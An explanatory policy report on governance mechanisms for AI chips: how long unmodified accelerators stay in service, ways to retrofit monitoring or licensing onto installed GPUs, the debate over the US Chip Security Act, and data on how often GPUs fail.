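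The share of old chips also differs by owner. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. At that rate, chips from before year 0 would be under 2% of a company's fleet after three years. If a rule only has to reach the fastest-growing developers, the transition is shorter than the table suggests. But OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and old chips will remain a larger share of the fleet for longer at companies that buy more slowly.

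### When only some new chips carry the mechanism

Gomes's argument has a condition attached, namely that *all* newly made accelerators ship with attestation. Suppose instead that only a fraction a of new computing power carries the mechanism, and call the share from the earlier formula s. The older chips are s of the total. New chips are the remaining 1 − s, and a fraction 1 − a of those lacks the mechanism too. Adding the two gives:

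unmodified share = s + (1 − a) × (1 − s) = (1 − a) + a × s

As the older chips disappear, s falls to zero and the unmodified share falls to 1 − a. The share never goes lower, however long the government waits and however fast sales grow, because some of the new chips bought each year lack the mechanism.

Epoch's sales table suggests realistic values for a. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia accounted for about 61% of the computing power sold, Google for 20%, Amazon for 10%, AMD for 5% and Huawei for 3%. If every designer except Huawei took part, the floor would be about 3%, and with 2.5-fold growth and a six-year service life, the unmodified share after three years would be about 9%. If only Nvidia took part, the floor would be 39% and the share after three years would be 43%.

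Whether a chip carries the mechanism could also depend on the buyer's country. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 10% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If chips going to China lacked the mechanism and all others had it, the unmodified share would be about 15% after three years and would never drop below 10%. If growth stays at 2.5-fold, excluding China would add more to the three-year share than extending every chip's service life from four to eight years.

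These floors stay fixed only if designers outside the rule keep the same market share. If Huawei or another Chinese company sells a growing share of the world's accelerators, a falls and the floor rises. The unmodified share could then start rising again after years of decline, however much the total grows.

Even a chip designer that adopts a mechanism does not switch all its sales at once. Nvidia's Blackwell began shipping in the fourth quarter of 2024 and made up about 41% of the computing power Nvidia sold that quarter. Its share rose to 77% in the next quarter and 95% in the third quarter of 2025. If a mechanism arrived with a new generation at the same pace, the share of new computing power that carries it would take about a year to approach its final value.

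By mid-2026, some 18 to 21 months after it began shipping, Nvidia's Blackwell generation made up 50% of the world's peak computing power, according to iXBT. If Blackwell had been the first generation with a governance mechanism and no other designer had adopted one, half of the world's computing power would still have lacked it. If every designer had begun including one on the same day, the formula would put that share at 20 to 25% after the same period.

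Wider coverage can therefore be worth some delay. Suppose Nvidia could put mechanisms in all its chips today, while an agreement that included every designer would take two more years. Three years from now, the Nvidia-only rule would leave about 43% of computing power without mechanisms, and the later agreement would leave about 40%. If the agreement took only one more year, it would leave 16%. A government could also start with Nvidia and extend the rule later, which would do better than either plan alone. But if a hurried national mandate would make a broad agreement less likely, then on these figures it is better to wait for the agreement, provided that sales keep growing at roughly the present rate.

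## The case for upgrading chips already installed

The dilution figures assume that a chip sold without a mechanism never gets one. People who favor retrofits, which add a governance function after manufacture, reject that assumption. If upgrades reach a fraction r of the older computing power, the unmodified share drops from s to (1 − r) × s. A government can then wait longer to require mechanisms in new chips and still meet the same target.

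If upgrades reach 60% of the older computing power and chips run for six years, the benefit of upgrading depends on how fast computing power grows. With 2.5-fold yearly growth, mechanisms that first ship two years before a target date leave 16% of the fleet unmodified, and upgrades cut that to about 6%. Without upgrades, a government would have to start three years ahead to reach 6%, so upgrades shorten the lead time it needs by a year. They shorten it more when growth is slow. With 1.2-fold growth, starting one year ahead leaves 30% unmodified after upgrades, while starting three years ahead without upgrades leaves 37%.

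The 60% is an illustration. The real figure depends on which chips can be upgraded and whether their owners agree. An upgraded chip may also be less trustworthy than one built with the mechanism. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), the engineering volume of the flexHEG series, compares software, firmware and added hardware on these points. Software and firmware are the quickest to deploy, but they rely on whatever security the chip already has.

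### Software that is already running

In December 2025 Nvidia announced opt-in software that data center operators can install to monitor their own GPUs. The software can also estimate a chip's location from how long the chip takes to reply. An Nvidia official quoted in The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* said it is about as precise as other internet-based location services.

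Nvidia made the service generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the service also runs attestation, daily or on demand. The service is free, and operators can read the program's source code.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software only monitors GPUs, and Nvidia cannot use it to switch them off. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs thought the software was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to take part.

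Nvidia has since made it harder for cloud providers to decline. In November 2026 it reportedly began requiring providers in Southeast Asia to enroll to become official Nvidia partners, which get preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On November 30 it announced that it would require the tool at all "neoclouds" outside the US, companies that rent out computing on Nvidia chips. The tool monitored more than 100,000 data center GPUs at the time, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. That is about 1% of the roughly 10 million accelerators Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. When Infobae published *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), Nvidia had not specified a start date, the chip generations covered or the consequences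 of refusing.

The announcement suggests that a chipmaker can get software onto installed chips without a law requiring it, as long as the owners want to buy more chips. A US server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would adopt the tool if that helped get its sales approved. An owner who has stopped buying from Nvidia does not have that reason to adopt it.

The strength of a location check depends on how well the chip can prove its identity. Fleet Intelligence runs on Hopper GPUs but offers attestation only on the two newer generations. This limit seems to come from the service rather than the chip, because NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the process for a single chip as identical on Hopper and Blackwell. Ampere is not on the list of supported chips, although NVIDIA was examining options for both Hopper and Ampere in late 2025.

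Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate this kind of check as highly effective and not invasive. They suggest running it continuously and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. It does not work before installation, because a chip in a warehouse cannot respond. The check need not reveal much about the owner. According to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a more secure device could measure its own distance from a known server and report only that it is inside a permitted area.

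Software can also produce evidence about what a chip computed. In a scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, the server's processor and the GPU each hold a secret key. These keys sign a record of the software present at the start and a temporary key, which then signs all the code and data loaded afterward. The developer gives the full logs to an auditor, who checks them against the signatures. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on versions of this in 2025. Full logs reveal a lot about a model, so a later version might have a program do the auditor's checks and issue a certificate showing only that the job passed.

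The signatures show what ran under protection, but the owner can still run something else without it. An auditor therefore has to account for the remaining time. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. For example, a data center with 10,000 GPUs has 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If signed records cover 90% of them, the owner has to show that the remaining 720,000 are too few for a prohibited training run.

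Petrie and Aarne think such software may be secure enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. They doubt it would withstand a sophisticated owner, such as a state, with unrestricted access to the machines.

### Recognizing a chip without its key

Both uses of software rely on a secret key inside the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to recognize chips by small manufacturing differences instead. In their test, the GPU's processing units race to add one to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so varies from chip to chip. The verifier sends a random number, called a seed, that sets which threads take part and how long each one waits. Every seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot answer a new challenge by replaying an old response.

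The test used 24 rented Nvidia H200s, with two seeds per chip and ten runs per seed, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the reference and the other two as the test. Matching a single test run to its closest reference identified the right chip 98.8% of the time. Taking the better match from two test runs identified it every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

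This is a good result for software that needs no special equipment, but 24 chips of one model is a small sample. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints stay the same after transport, restarts, temperature changes and years of use. Timing may be the harder problem for location checks. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so if run times varied by only 1%, the uncertainty would be 29 milliseconds, enough time for light to travel more than 4,000 kilometers and back.

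The plan also calls for recording each chip's fingerprints before sale. For chips already in service, a verifier would have to do this on site, where it could be sure which chip produced each fingerprint.

### Firmware that needs a license

A firmware update could make a chip stop working, which monitoring software cannot do. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a minimal version of offline licensing that could go onto chips already sold. An offline license is an operating license that allows one chip a number of clock cycles. The chip handles it as follows:

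1. At start-up, secure boot checks the firmware.
2. The chip looks for a license with a sensible allowance that passes the usual checks of signature, serial number and chip ID. The regulator's public key is part of the firmware.
3. If it finds none, it asks for a license and does no computing until a valid one arrives.
4. If it finds one, it records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
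5. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip stops and returns to step 2.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which a GPU running at 1.5 to 2 billion cycles a second would use up in six to eight days. A regulator that stopped issuing such licenses could halt a chip in about a week without any connection to it, unless the owner had stockpiled licenses. To discourage this, Petrie suggests asking for signed proof that a chip has used its old licenses before issuing more.

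The chip has to record used licenses somewhere the owner cannot rewrite. One-time fuses would work, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 spare fuses and each license used one, licenses would have to last at least 18 days on average to cover five years. Restarts would use up fuses faster, because the chip loses any unused allowance when it loses power. Alternatively, the chip could send the regulator a new random request at every start-up and wait for a signed reply. This needs no fuses but makes the system more complicated.

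Petrie concludes from Nvidia's product brief that the H100 already has the most important security features. It has secure boot, and it blocks a return to older firmware, which implies that some of its memory is hard to alter. He could not tell how much of that memory was free. He estimates that chips with these features could support licensing within about a year, and that the same licenses would work on later chips with stronger hardware.

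Nvidia would have to write or at least sign the update, because secure boot rejects firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed. Owners would then have to install it. A government could order them to or, failing that, make installation a condition of easy approval for future chip purchases. Nvidia could also tie the warranty to it. An updated chip could prove by attestation that it runs the new firmware and cannot return to the old version. An owner who refuses the update keeps a chip that works without licenses, so the update is much less reliable on installed chips than on new ones, which can ship with it.

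Licensing could also enforce software checks, which otherwise lack enforcement. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a regulator issue the next license only after auditors have seen evidence that the chip's recent work followed the rules. The firmware would still be proprietary, which is a drawback between rival states.

### Hardware added to the server

An outside company could instead add flexHEG's monitoring processor, which Petrie and Aarne call a guarantee processor, as a separate device. The processor can be much simpler than a GPU, so its makers could publish the whole design, and rival governments could compare randomly chosen units with the published design.

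The easiest way to connect a monitoring device to an installed chip is from the outside. An existing flexHEG prototype takes high-resolution measurements of power use, which an owner would struggle to falsify without physical changes. But power use gives little information about what a chip is computing, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify workloads from such measurements alone when the owner is a state trying to mislead them.

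A card in a spare expansion slot might get much better data by reading the GPU's memory directly. Nvidia lets other companies' devices do this, but as of early 2025 its confidential computing mode blocked it. Until Nvidia changes the mode, an owner might have to choose between this card and software attestation.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card a strong candidate for hosting a guarantee processor. The card carries traffic between a server and the rest of the cluster, so a processor there could observe the data and control where it goes. Amazon already puts its own network cards into Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, so swapping the card is practical in at least some systems.

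A replacement card could also limit the size of a cluster. Before a job starts, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor requests permission and its partners' public keys from an outside authority. It then creates a random session key and sends each approved partner a separately encrypted copy. Other chips cannot read the traffic, even if somebody wires them into the network.

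Encrypting the data an H100 exchanges with the rest of its server and the wider network takes little computing power. The chip can exchange about 128 billion bytes a second this way. At roughly 75 operations per byte, encrypting all of it takes 9.6 × 10^12 operations a second, or about 0.5% of the 1.98 × 10^15 the chip can perform. Encrypting the faster direct links between GPUs would take over 3%. Data on those direct links bypasses the network card, however, so a job that fits inside one 72-GPU rack would never pass through the card.

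Upgrading installed chips doesn't require chip designers to change their silicon, but the owner has to let somebody open every server. Large cloud companies have built their own network hardware and encryption, and replacing them would be expensive. Somebody also has to find the servers, and Scher and Thiergart list tracking existing chips among the tasks that have to begin early.

The guarantee processor needs protection from the owner, so Petrie and Aarne pair it with a secure enclosure. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects a breach and permanently disables the accelerator. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery or self-destruct mechanism. For the tamper-evident type, they suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear materials, and data centers typically have the cameras already.

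An enclosure can surround a single board, a server, a rack or a building. Larger ones are easier to design because they don't need to fit a particular chip, but they have to be opened more often for repairs. If 2% of accelerators failed each year, an enclosure around eight of them would have a 15% chance of being opened for a repair within a year. For an enclosure around 72, the chance would be 77%.

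Builders could seal some spare chips inside the enclosure. This suits Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, but it is harder with Google's TPUs, which are connected in a grid, so one dead chip disrupts the routing. Any enclosure must also let out a lot of heat, up to 1,200 watts per chip for Nvidia's B200.

Makers of cryptographic hardware have built tamper-resistant enclosures for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices, from IBM and Private Machines, held the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for such equipment, and nobody had publicly broken them. Petrie and Aarne still expected that a state could defeat the best enclosures, but they could not estimate the cost per device.

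### Equipment and inspectors in the data center

Checks can also run entirely outside the server. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a scheme in which data centers install hardware built only for verification, and the states involved set up a mutually verified data center where they can run checks without exposing each other's secrets. In one use Scher and Thiergart describe for such a center, operators keep a register of their jobs, and a verifier reruns parts of some jobs there to see whether the register is accurate.

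Harack and colleagues made the pessimistic assumptions that developers could train large models across many small data centers with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, and that treaties might have to cover secret military and intelligence uses. They still judged that states could verify rules on data center computing after five years of serious effort, though not today. In principle, the scheme could cover chips of any age, from any designer, because its equipment sits outside the chip.

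Equipment that limits the bandwidth between groups of chips, an approach Scher and Thiergart favor, may be ready sooner. A group of 128 chips, for example, would keep its fast internal links but have only a slow connection to the outside. That connection could carry the text a model reads and writes, but not the updates that chips exchange during a large training run. Operators could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would need physical access but no access to code. The limit would have to tighten as methods of training over slow connections improve.

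Inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras immediately, without any of this equipment, if governments let them in. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and remote video as less effective, partly because an owner could use AI to fake the footage. They also give a high rating to random return requests, which require an owner to send back particular chips at short notice.

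Three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro were charged in a 2026 US indictment with conspiring to smuggle chips to China, and the case gives an idea of how inspections can go wrong. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme involved non-working replica servers with copied serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection. They advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs. Requesting a signed attestation from each chip would also check this, since a replica has no key to sign with.

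### Which chips each route leaves out

| Route | Nvidia Ampere (from 2020) | Nvidia Hopper (from 2022) | Nvidia Blackwell (from 2024) | Other designers' chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | Not supported | Supported, without attestation | Supported, with attestation | No |
| Signed workload records | No | Yes | Yes | Only with comparable security hardware |
| Licensing firmware | Not established | Probably, judging by the H100 | Probably | Only with similar features and the maker's help |
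| Added guarantee processor | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Possible in principle | Possible in principle, but TPU grids are harder to seal |
| Inspections and facility equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Leaving out Ampere matters less every year, because its share of Nvidia's computing power has probably fallen from 21% at the end of 2024 to well below 10% now. The more important omission is other designers, who account for about a third of all computing power and keep selling new chips.

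### Whether tamper evidence is enough

The main objection to retrofits is that they protect less well than built-in mechanisms against an owner with physical access to the chips. Petrie and Aarne reply that tamper evidence is enough for verification, even if the hardware can be broken, as long as an owner can't tamper with many devices without being noticed.

Random inspections could plausibly detect large-scale tampering. Suppose a country has tampered with 1,000 of its 100,000 declared chips, and inspectors examine 300 at random. The probability that they pick at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If they recognize tampering only half the time, they need to examine 600 chips to have the same chance of detecting it. A country that altered ten chips would probably escape detection, but that is far too few to train a frontier model.

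This reply fits agreements between states that want to stay in them and would face consequences if caught breaking them. The reply also depends on frequent access to data centers, which governments may refuse. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that such access can often substitute for technology that does not yet exist, though they say most of the verification methods they studied still need years of research. Petrie and Aarne suggest that states could use the existing software, backed by seals, extra sensors and their own intelligence agencies.

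Tamper evidence fits export controls less well, because smuggled chips are not in buildings that inspectors may enter. It also doesn't help against a country that openly leaves an agreement and keeps computing. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want enclosures that disable the accelerator if somebody breaks in. Some of these could also be retrofitted, for example using capacitors that destroy the chip with a voltage surge, but other designs have to be part of the chip from the start. A government that only wants to check declared data centers can therefore make up for much of a missed tape-out with seals and inspectors, but missing it is a much bigger setback for a government that wants to stop an unwilling owner.

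## The case against a mandatory deadline

A government that wants the power to stop unwilling owners cannot easily add it to chips after tape-out, so it has a strong reason to set chipmakers a deadline. Nvidia, its trade association and some cybersecurity specialists oppose such requirements. Some of their objections apply however slowly a mechanism is introduced. Others concern only the danger of fixing a design too early, and these grow stronger the longer chips stay in service.

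In the United States the dispute has centered on the Chip Security Act, a bill meant to keep exported AI chips from reaching China.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

As introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. The Secretary would also have had a year to study stronger functions, including checks on a chip's workload and ways to alter chips that smugglers had acquired.

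Later drafts gave the industry more time and more choice. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (July 2025) replaced the 180 days with a year and accepted periodic inspections or company certifications in place of signals from the chip. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, the bill's House sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding a version of it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026).

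| | May 2025 text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days of enactment | Within one year |
| Ways to comply | Location verification | Location signals, audits, company attestations or other methods the Secretary accepts |
| Review of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years, then yearly for three years |
| After the review | Secretary must require suitable mechanisms within two years | Secretary may require them within two years |
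| Disabling chips | Review covers ways to alter smuggled chips | No duty to require a kill switch |
| New location hardware | Not addressed | No duty to require it |

The last two rows of the amendment free the Secretary from a duty but do not clearly forbid choosing such functions later. The amendment also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would not help a verifier monitor American developers' domestic training runs.

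By November 2026 the Senate's version of the annual defense bill included the Act, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put it in the final package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bill had changed little in those talks, but that Congress still had to publish and pass the package.

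If the package becomes law around the end of 2026 and the June timetable is kept, the first requirement will apply by about the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030, or ever. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) considers this far too slow, but claims no legal expertise and notes that the dates are only upper limits. Rehman also wants random inspections, because owners who know the date of a periodic inspection can move chips beforehand.

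A year is less than the 18 months to four years that CNAS allowed for technical work on new mechanisms, and the bill limits the first requirement to techniques feasible on the day of enactment. Chipmakers could therefore comply without changing any silicon. The later deadline is the one that matters for chip design, and the June text made it optional.

### Objections to any built-in control

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., made the best-known argument against built-in controls in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), where he wrote that the company's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors". Nvidia's GPUs run in MRI machines, air-traffic systems and supercomputers, so someone who gained control of a shutdown function could do damage far outside AI. GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA say no to adding backdoors and killswitches in their GPUs*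 (2025) quotes Reber calling such a function "a gift to hackers and hostile actors".

Most of his examples fall outside the Act, which covers only chips for data centers. But the argument is a good one against operating licenses. With an off-switch like Petrie's, anyone who disabled the licensing service could idle every chip that depended on it, and anyone who stole the signing key could license smuggled chips.

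The security objection is weaker against a check that only reports where a chip is. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* still extends the objection to location verification, and warns of effects on allied countries that rely on American technology. Any extra program that answers outside requests gives attackers another target, but the added risk depends on what the program can do. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, for example, can only monitor.

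TweakTown's *NVIDIA on its AI GPUs* suggests that in 2025 Nvidia preferred software that users control to permanent flaws in hardware. By that standard, the Act's first requirement should be tolerable, since software can meet it. Nvidia could still object to compulsion, but it weakened that objection in November 2026 when it announced that it would make the tool a condition for cloud companies abroad.

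Lost sales and foreign distrust are harder to assess. In the week before Reber's post, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls, and demanded documents about an alleged backdoor (CPO Magazine, *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor "Kill Switch" in AI Chips*). According to a news report reposted as Aggregoctt's *Nvidia warns of disaster*, the agency claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied the allegations.

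The Chip Security Act was less than three months old at the time and had no legal force. If Nvidia's denial was true, Chinese officials were suspicious of a chip that had none of the functions in question. Opponents can conclude that even discussing such controls reduces trust in American companies. But the episode also suggests that leaving the functions out does not earn trust, at least from a government that probably has its own reasons to favor domestic chips.

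China is also a poor guide to the sales at stake. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from there, although Eastland reports that the company still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. The Act would matter more to buyers in places such as Malaysia, Singapore and Europe, and the H20 dispute is weak evidence of how they would react. These buyers have few other suppliers for now, since Huawei's share of sales is small. A mandate that lasts for many years is riskier, because a rival could advertise that its chips have no American controls once they were good enough.

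The Act's sponsors anticipated some of these objections. The Senate text says that chips with security mechanisms could go to more partner countries in larger shipments, which would raise sales. The June amendment would also let the Secretary waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. The Secretary would first have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification, and meet other conditions, including finding that existing export-control powers had failed to deal with uncontrolled foreign chips.

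Nvidia also disputes the need for new rules. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company told MIT Technology Review that the known diversion of controlled American products was negligible compared with the capacity China already has. But known cases are a lower bound, and location checks exist partly to find the unknown ones. A stronger objection is that location checks miss Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad, since no chip has to cross a border.

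### Whether the technology is ready

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". This is an objection to moving too fast, since more time and testing could resolve it.

That argument has not held up well for location checks. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the opposite, responding in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, but the company was already offering location software by then. Infobae also reports a September 2026 finding by the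 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research center, that signals from the chip were the cheapest of the Act's options.

The objection still applies to on-chip operating licenses and monitoring processors, which remain untested against physical attack. A legislator who set a date for them would be guessing, and the deadline would add to the commercial pressure to ship quickly, which already weakens security testing.

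### Long service lives also prolong mistakes

A badly designed governance mechanism may stay in a chip for years. The designer can replace faulty firmware, but a flaw in the silicon remains until the owner retires the chip. Supporters of early action raise a similar concern about chips sold without a mechanism, which may lack one for years.

The formula for the share of older chips can show how long such a mistake would last. Suppose that all new chips carry a mechanism from year 0, that researchers find a flaw in its silicon after one year, and that corrected chips take another two years to reach buyers. Three years of purchases then contain the flaw. With a six-year service life, those chips would make up the following shares of all computing power in service:

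| Yearly growth in installations | Year 3, when corrected chips arrive | Year 5 | Year 6 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 94% | 15% | 6% | Under 1% |
| 1.2-fold | 63% | 44% | 37% | 10% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% |

Owners would retire the last flawed chips in year 9, whatever the growth rate. With faster growth, the flawed share of computing power would peak higher and then fall more quickly. With flat sales, half of the world's AI computing power would have the flaw for three years after the correction. These figures assume that every designer makes the same mistake, which is unlikely if they work from separate designs but more likely under a single mandatory standard.

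Whether a flawed early mechanism is worse than waiting depends on what it does. If the government had waited until year 3 for a sound design, chips built before then would have had no mechanism. For attestation or metering, a broken early version leaves inspectors about as well off as waiting would have, provided they learn of the flaw. If they don't, they may trust false reports, which is worse than having none.

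A flaw in a shutdown function is more serious, because it can leave owners who have done nothing wrong worse off than if they had bought an ordinary chip. Long service lives are therefore a strong argument against an early deadline for off-switches, but a fairly weak one against an early deadline for functions that only produce evidence.

Waiting also only helps if somebody uses the time to improve the design. FlexHEG development seemed to have stalled by early 2026. Without funded research and attacks by outside testers, a three-year delay would probably still end in a rushed design.

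Even a mechanism that works as intended can become obsolete. A chip installed in mid-2025 with a six-year service life will run until mid-2031, and American policy has already shifted several times since it was installed. The May 2025 bill directed the Secretary to study workload checks and ways to alter smuggled chips, but the June 2026 amendment mentions neither. In November 2026, new Commerce Department rules took effect on remote access to chips abroad, which location checks don't prevent. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have operating licenses. A designer who had built every function listed in the first bill into a chip would have included some that later drafts dropped, and might then have needed some of those again.

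### Designs that can change after sale

Supporters reply that a chip can have fixed security hardware and changeable rules, as in the flexHEG design. This addresses shifting policy well but security flaws only partly, because an update cannot repair a weak enclosure or replace a public key wired into the silicon.

Someone must also sign the updates, and whoever controls the signing key can change the rules on every chip. This brings back the single point of control that Reber objected to. Requiring several independent parties to sign would make theft or abuse harder, but would also slow urgent repairs.

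Open designs would help with the distrust, because a foreign buyer would not have to rely on Nvidia's account of what a published guarantee processor does. Nvidia's location tool is only partly open, because the company controls the cloud service and the underlying firmware. Outside review is most useful before tape-out, when designers can still remove a flaw. After tape-out, publication may help attackers as much as it helps owners.

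The Act already takes a third approach, which is to stage the requirements, starting with audits and software. Before requiring anything stronger, the Secretary would have to examine its cost, its effect on performance, the vulnerabilities it might introduce and how much it would cost to defeat on a large scale. Opponents say a deadline would leave these questions unexamined.

Staging the requirements also has a drawback, because the stronger ones would apply to a chip only when someone exports or transfers it. If they took effect at the end of 2030, chips already in foreign data centers that stayed there could run without them for the rest of their service lives. A compromise would be to set an early date for the parts that only silicon can provide, such as protected keys and memory that an owner cannot rewrite, and to leave the rules to firmware. Opponents could still object to building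 in controls, even inactive ones. But the H100 already has some of these parts for ordinary security reasons, so the early requirement would mostly extend and harden what chipmakers sell today.

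## How long accelerators last physically and on company books

Chips sold without a governance mechanism, or with a flawed one, are a governance problem only while someone runs them. Some will break before their owners want to retire them. Engineers have published a lot about how often GPUs fail, but most were trying to keep large training runs going, so they usually counted interrupted jobs, and a job can stop without any chip breaking.

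### Interruptions and dead chips

In most large training runs all the GPUs work in step, so one fault stops the whole job, which then restarts from the last saved copy of the model. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 405B model used up to 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites that run alongside a cluster of 504 GPUs that had 17 failures in 55 days. The rates are about 0.17 and 0.22 interruptions per GPU per year. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost GPUs from that run at a rate of about a sixth per year.

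*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik et al., 2024) covers 11 months and 4 million jobs on two of Meta's research clusters, one with about 16,000 A100s and the other with about 8,000. Automatic checks tested every server at least every five minutes and took faulty ones out of service. Hardware failures affected 0.2% of jobs on the larger cluster, but these were mostly large jobs and accounted for about 19% of its GPU time.

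For every 1,000 servers, the larger cluster had 6.5 failures a day and the smaller one had 2.3. With eight GPUs in each server, that is about 0.30 and 0.11 failures per GPU per year. These counts include failures of network links, file storage and drivers. The larger cluster's daily rate per 1,000 servers ranged from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 during the study. A driver bug caused one rise, and bad network links on a handful of servers caused another. Worn-out chips do not recover, so most of that variation had nothing to do with how long GPUs last.

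Kokolis and colleagues separate transient hardware errors, such as a network link briefly dropping out, from permanent ones that need repair or replacement by a vendor. Staff swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller one, roughly matching the gap in failure rates. Both clusters were about equally busy, so they suggest that the larger one may have run jobs that strained its GPUs more.

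Estimates of the share of failures fixed by a simple restart vary widely. *Leto* (2026) cites 22.7% across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Many of the remaining failures are not dead chips and need only a reset or a reboot.

Meta has also published the causes of interruptions in a newer training job on about 32,000 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 678 interruptions, or 2.3 a day for every 1,000 servers. The GPUs' high-bandwidth memory was the most common cause, at 23%. Faults in the GPUs' computing units, once the top cause, had fallen to 7%. Other causes included software bugs, planned maintenance, cables and a firmware bug in storage drives.

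About 32% of the interruptions came from the GPU's own memory, computing units or temperature sensors. Assuming eight GPUs per server, about 3% of GPUs would have been scrapped a year if every such fault had ended with a scrapped chip. This estimate leaves out some GPU faults that Meta listed under connections to the server, and the rate may be higher in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, almost three times the rate per GPU of the smaller job. With the same mix of causes, and again assuming that every such fault ended with a scrapped chip, about 9% of GPUs would be scrapped a year.

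### How many GPUs operators replace

Few operators publish how many GPUs they had to throw away, which is the number that matters most here. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports it for Delta, a university supercomputer in Illinois.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 448 | 608 |
| Days observed | 895 | 146 |
| Serious errors logged | 14,821 | 1,821 |
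| GPUs replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replaced per year | About 0.4% | About 0.8% |

Almost none of the errors required replacing a GPU. Only two H100s were replaced, so their replacement rate is very uncertain, and the data are consistent with anything from about 0.1% to 3% a year. Delta's GPUs were also used less heavily than those in a commercial training cluster, averaging 51% utilization for the A100s and 41% for the H100s. The record starts when the system went into regular operation, so it excludes any chips that failed in earlier testing.

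IBM reported hardware failures of 2 to 5% a month on its AI clusters, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026). If every failure had been permanent, 22 to 46% of the hardware would have been lost after a year. But the figure covers hardware in general, and many of the failures needed vendor repair, after which equipment can return to service.

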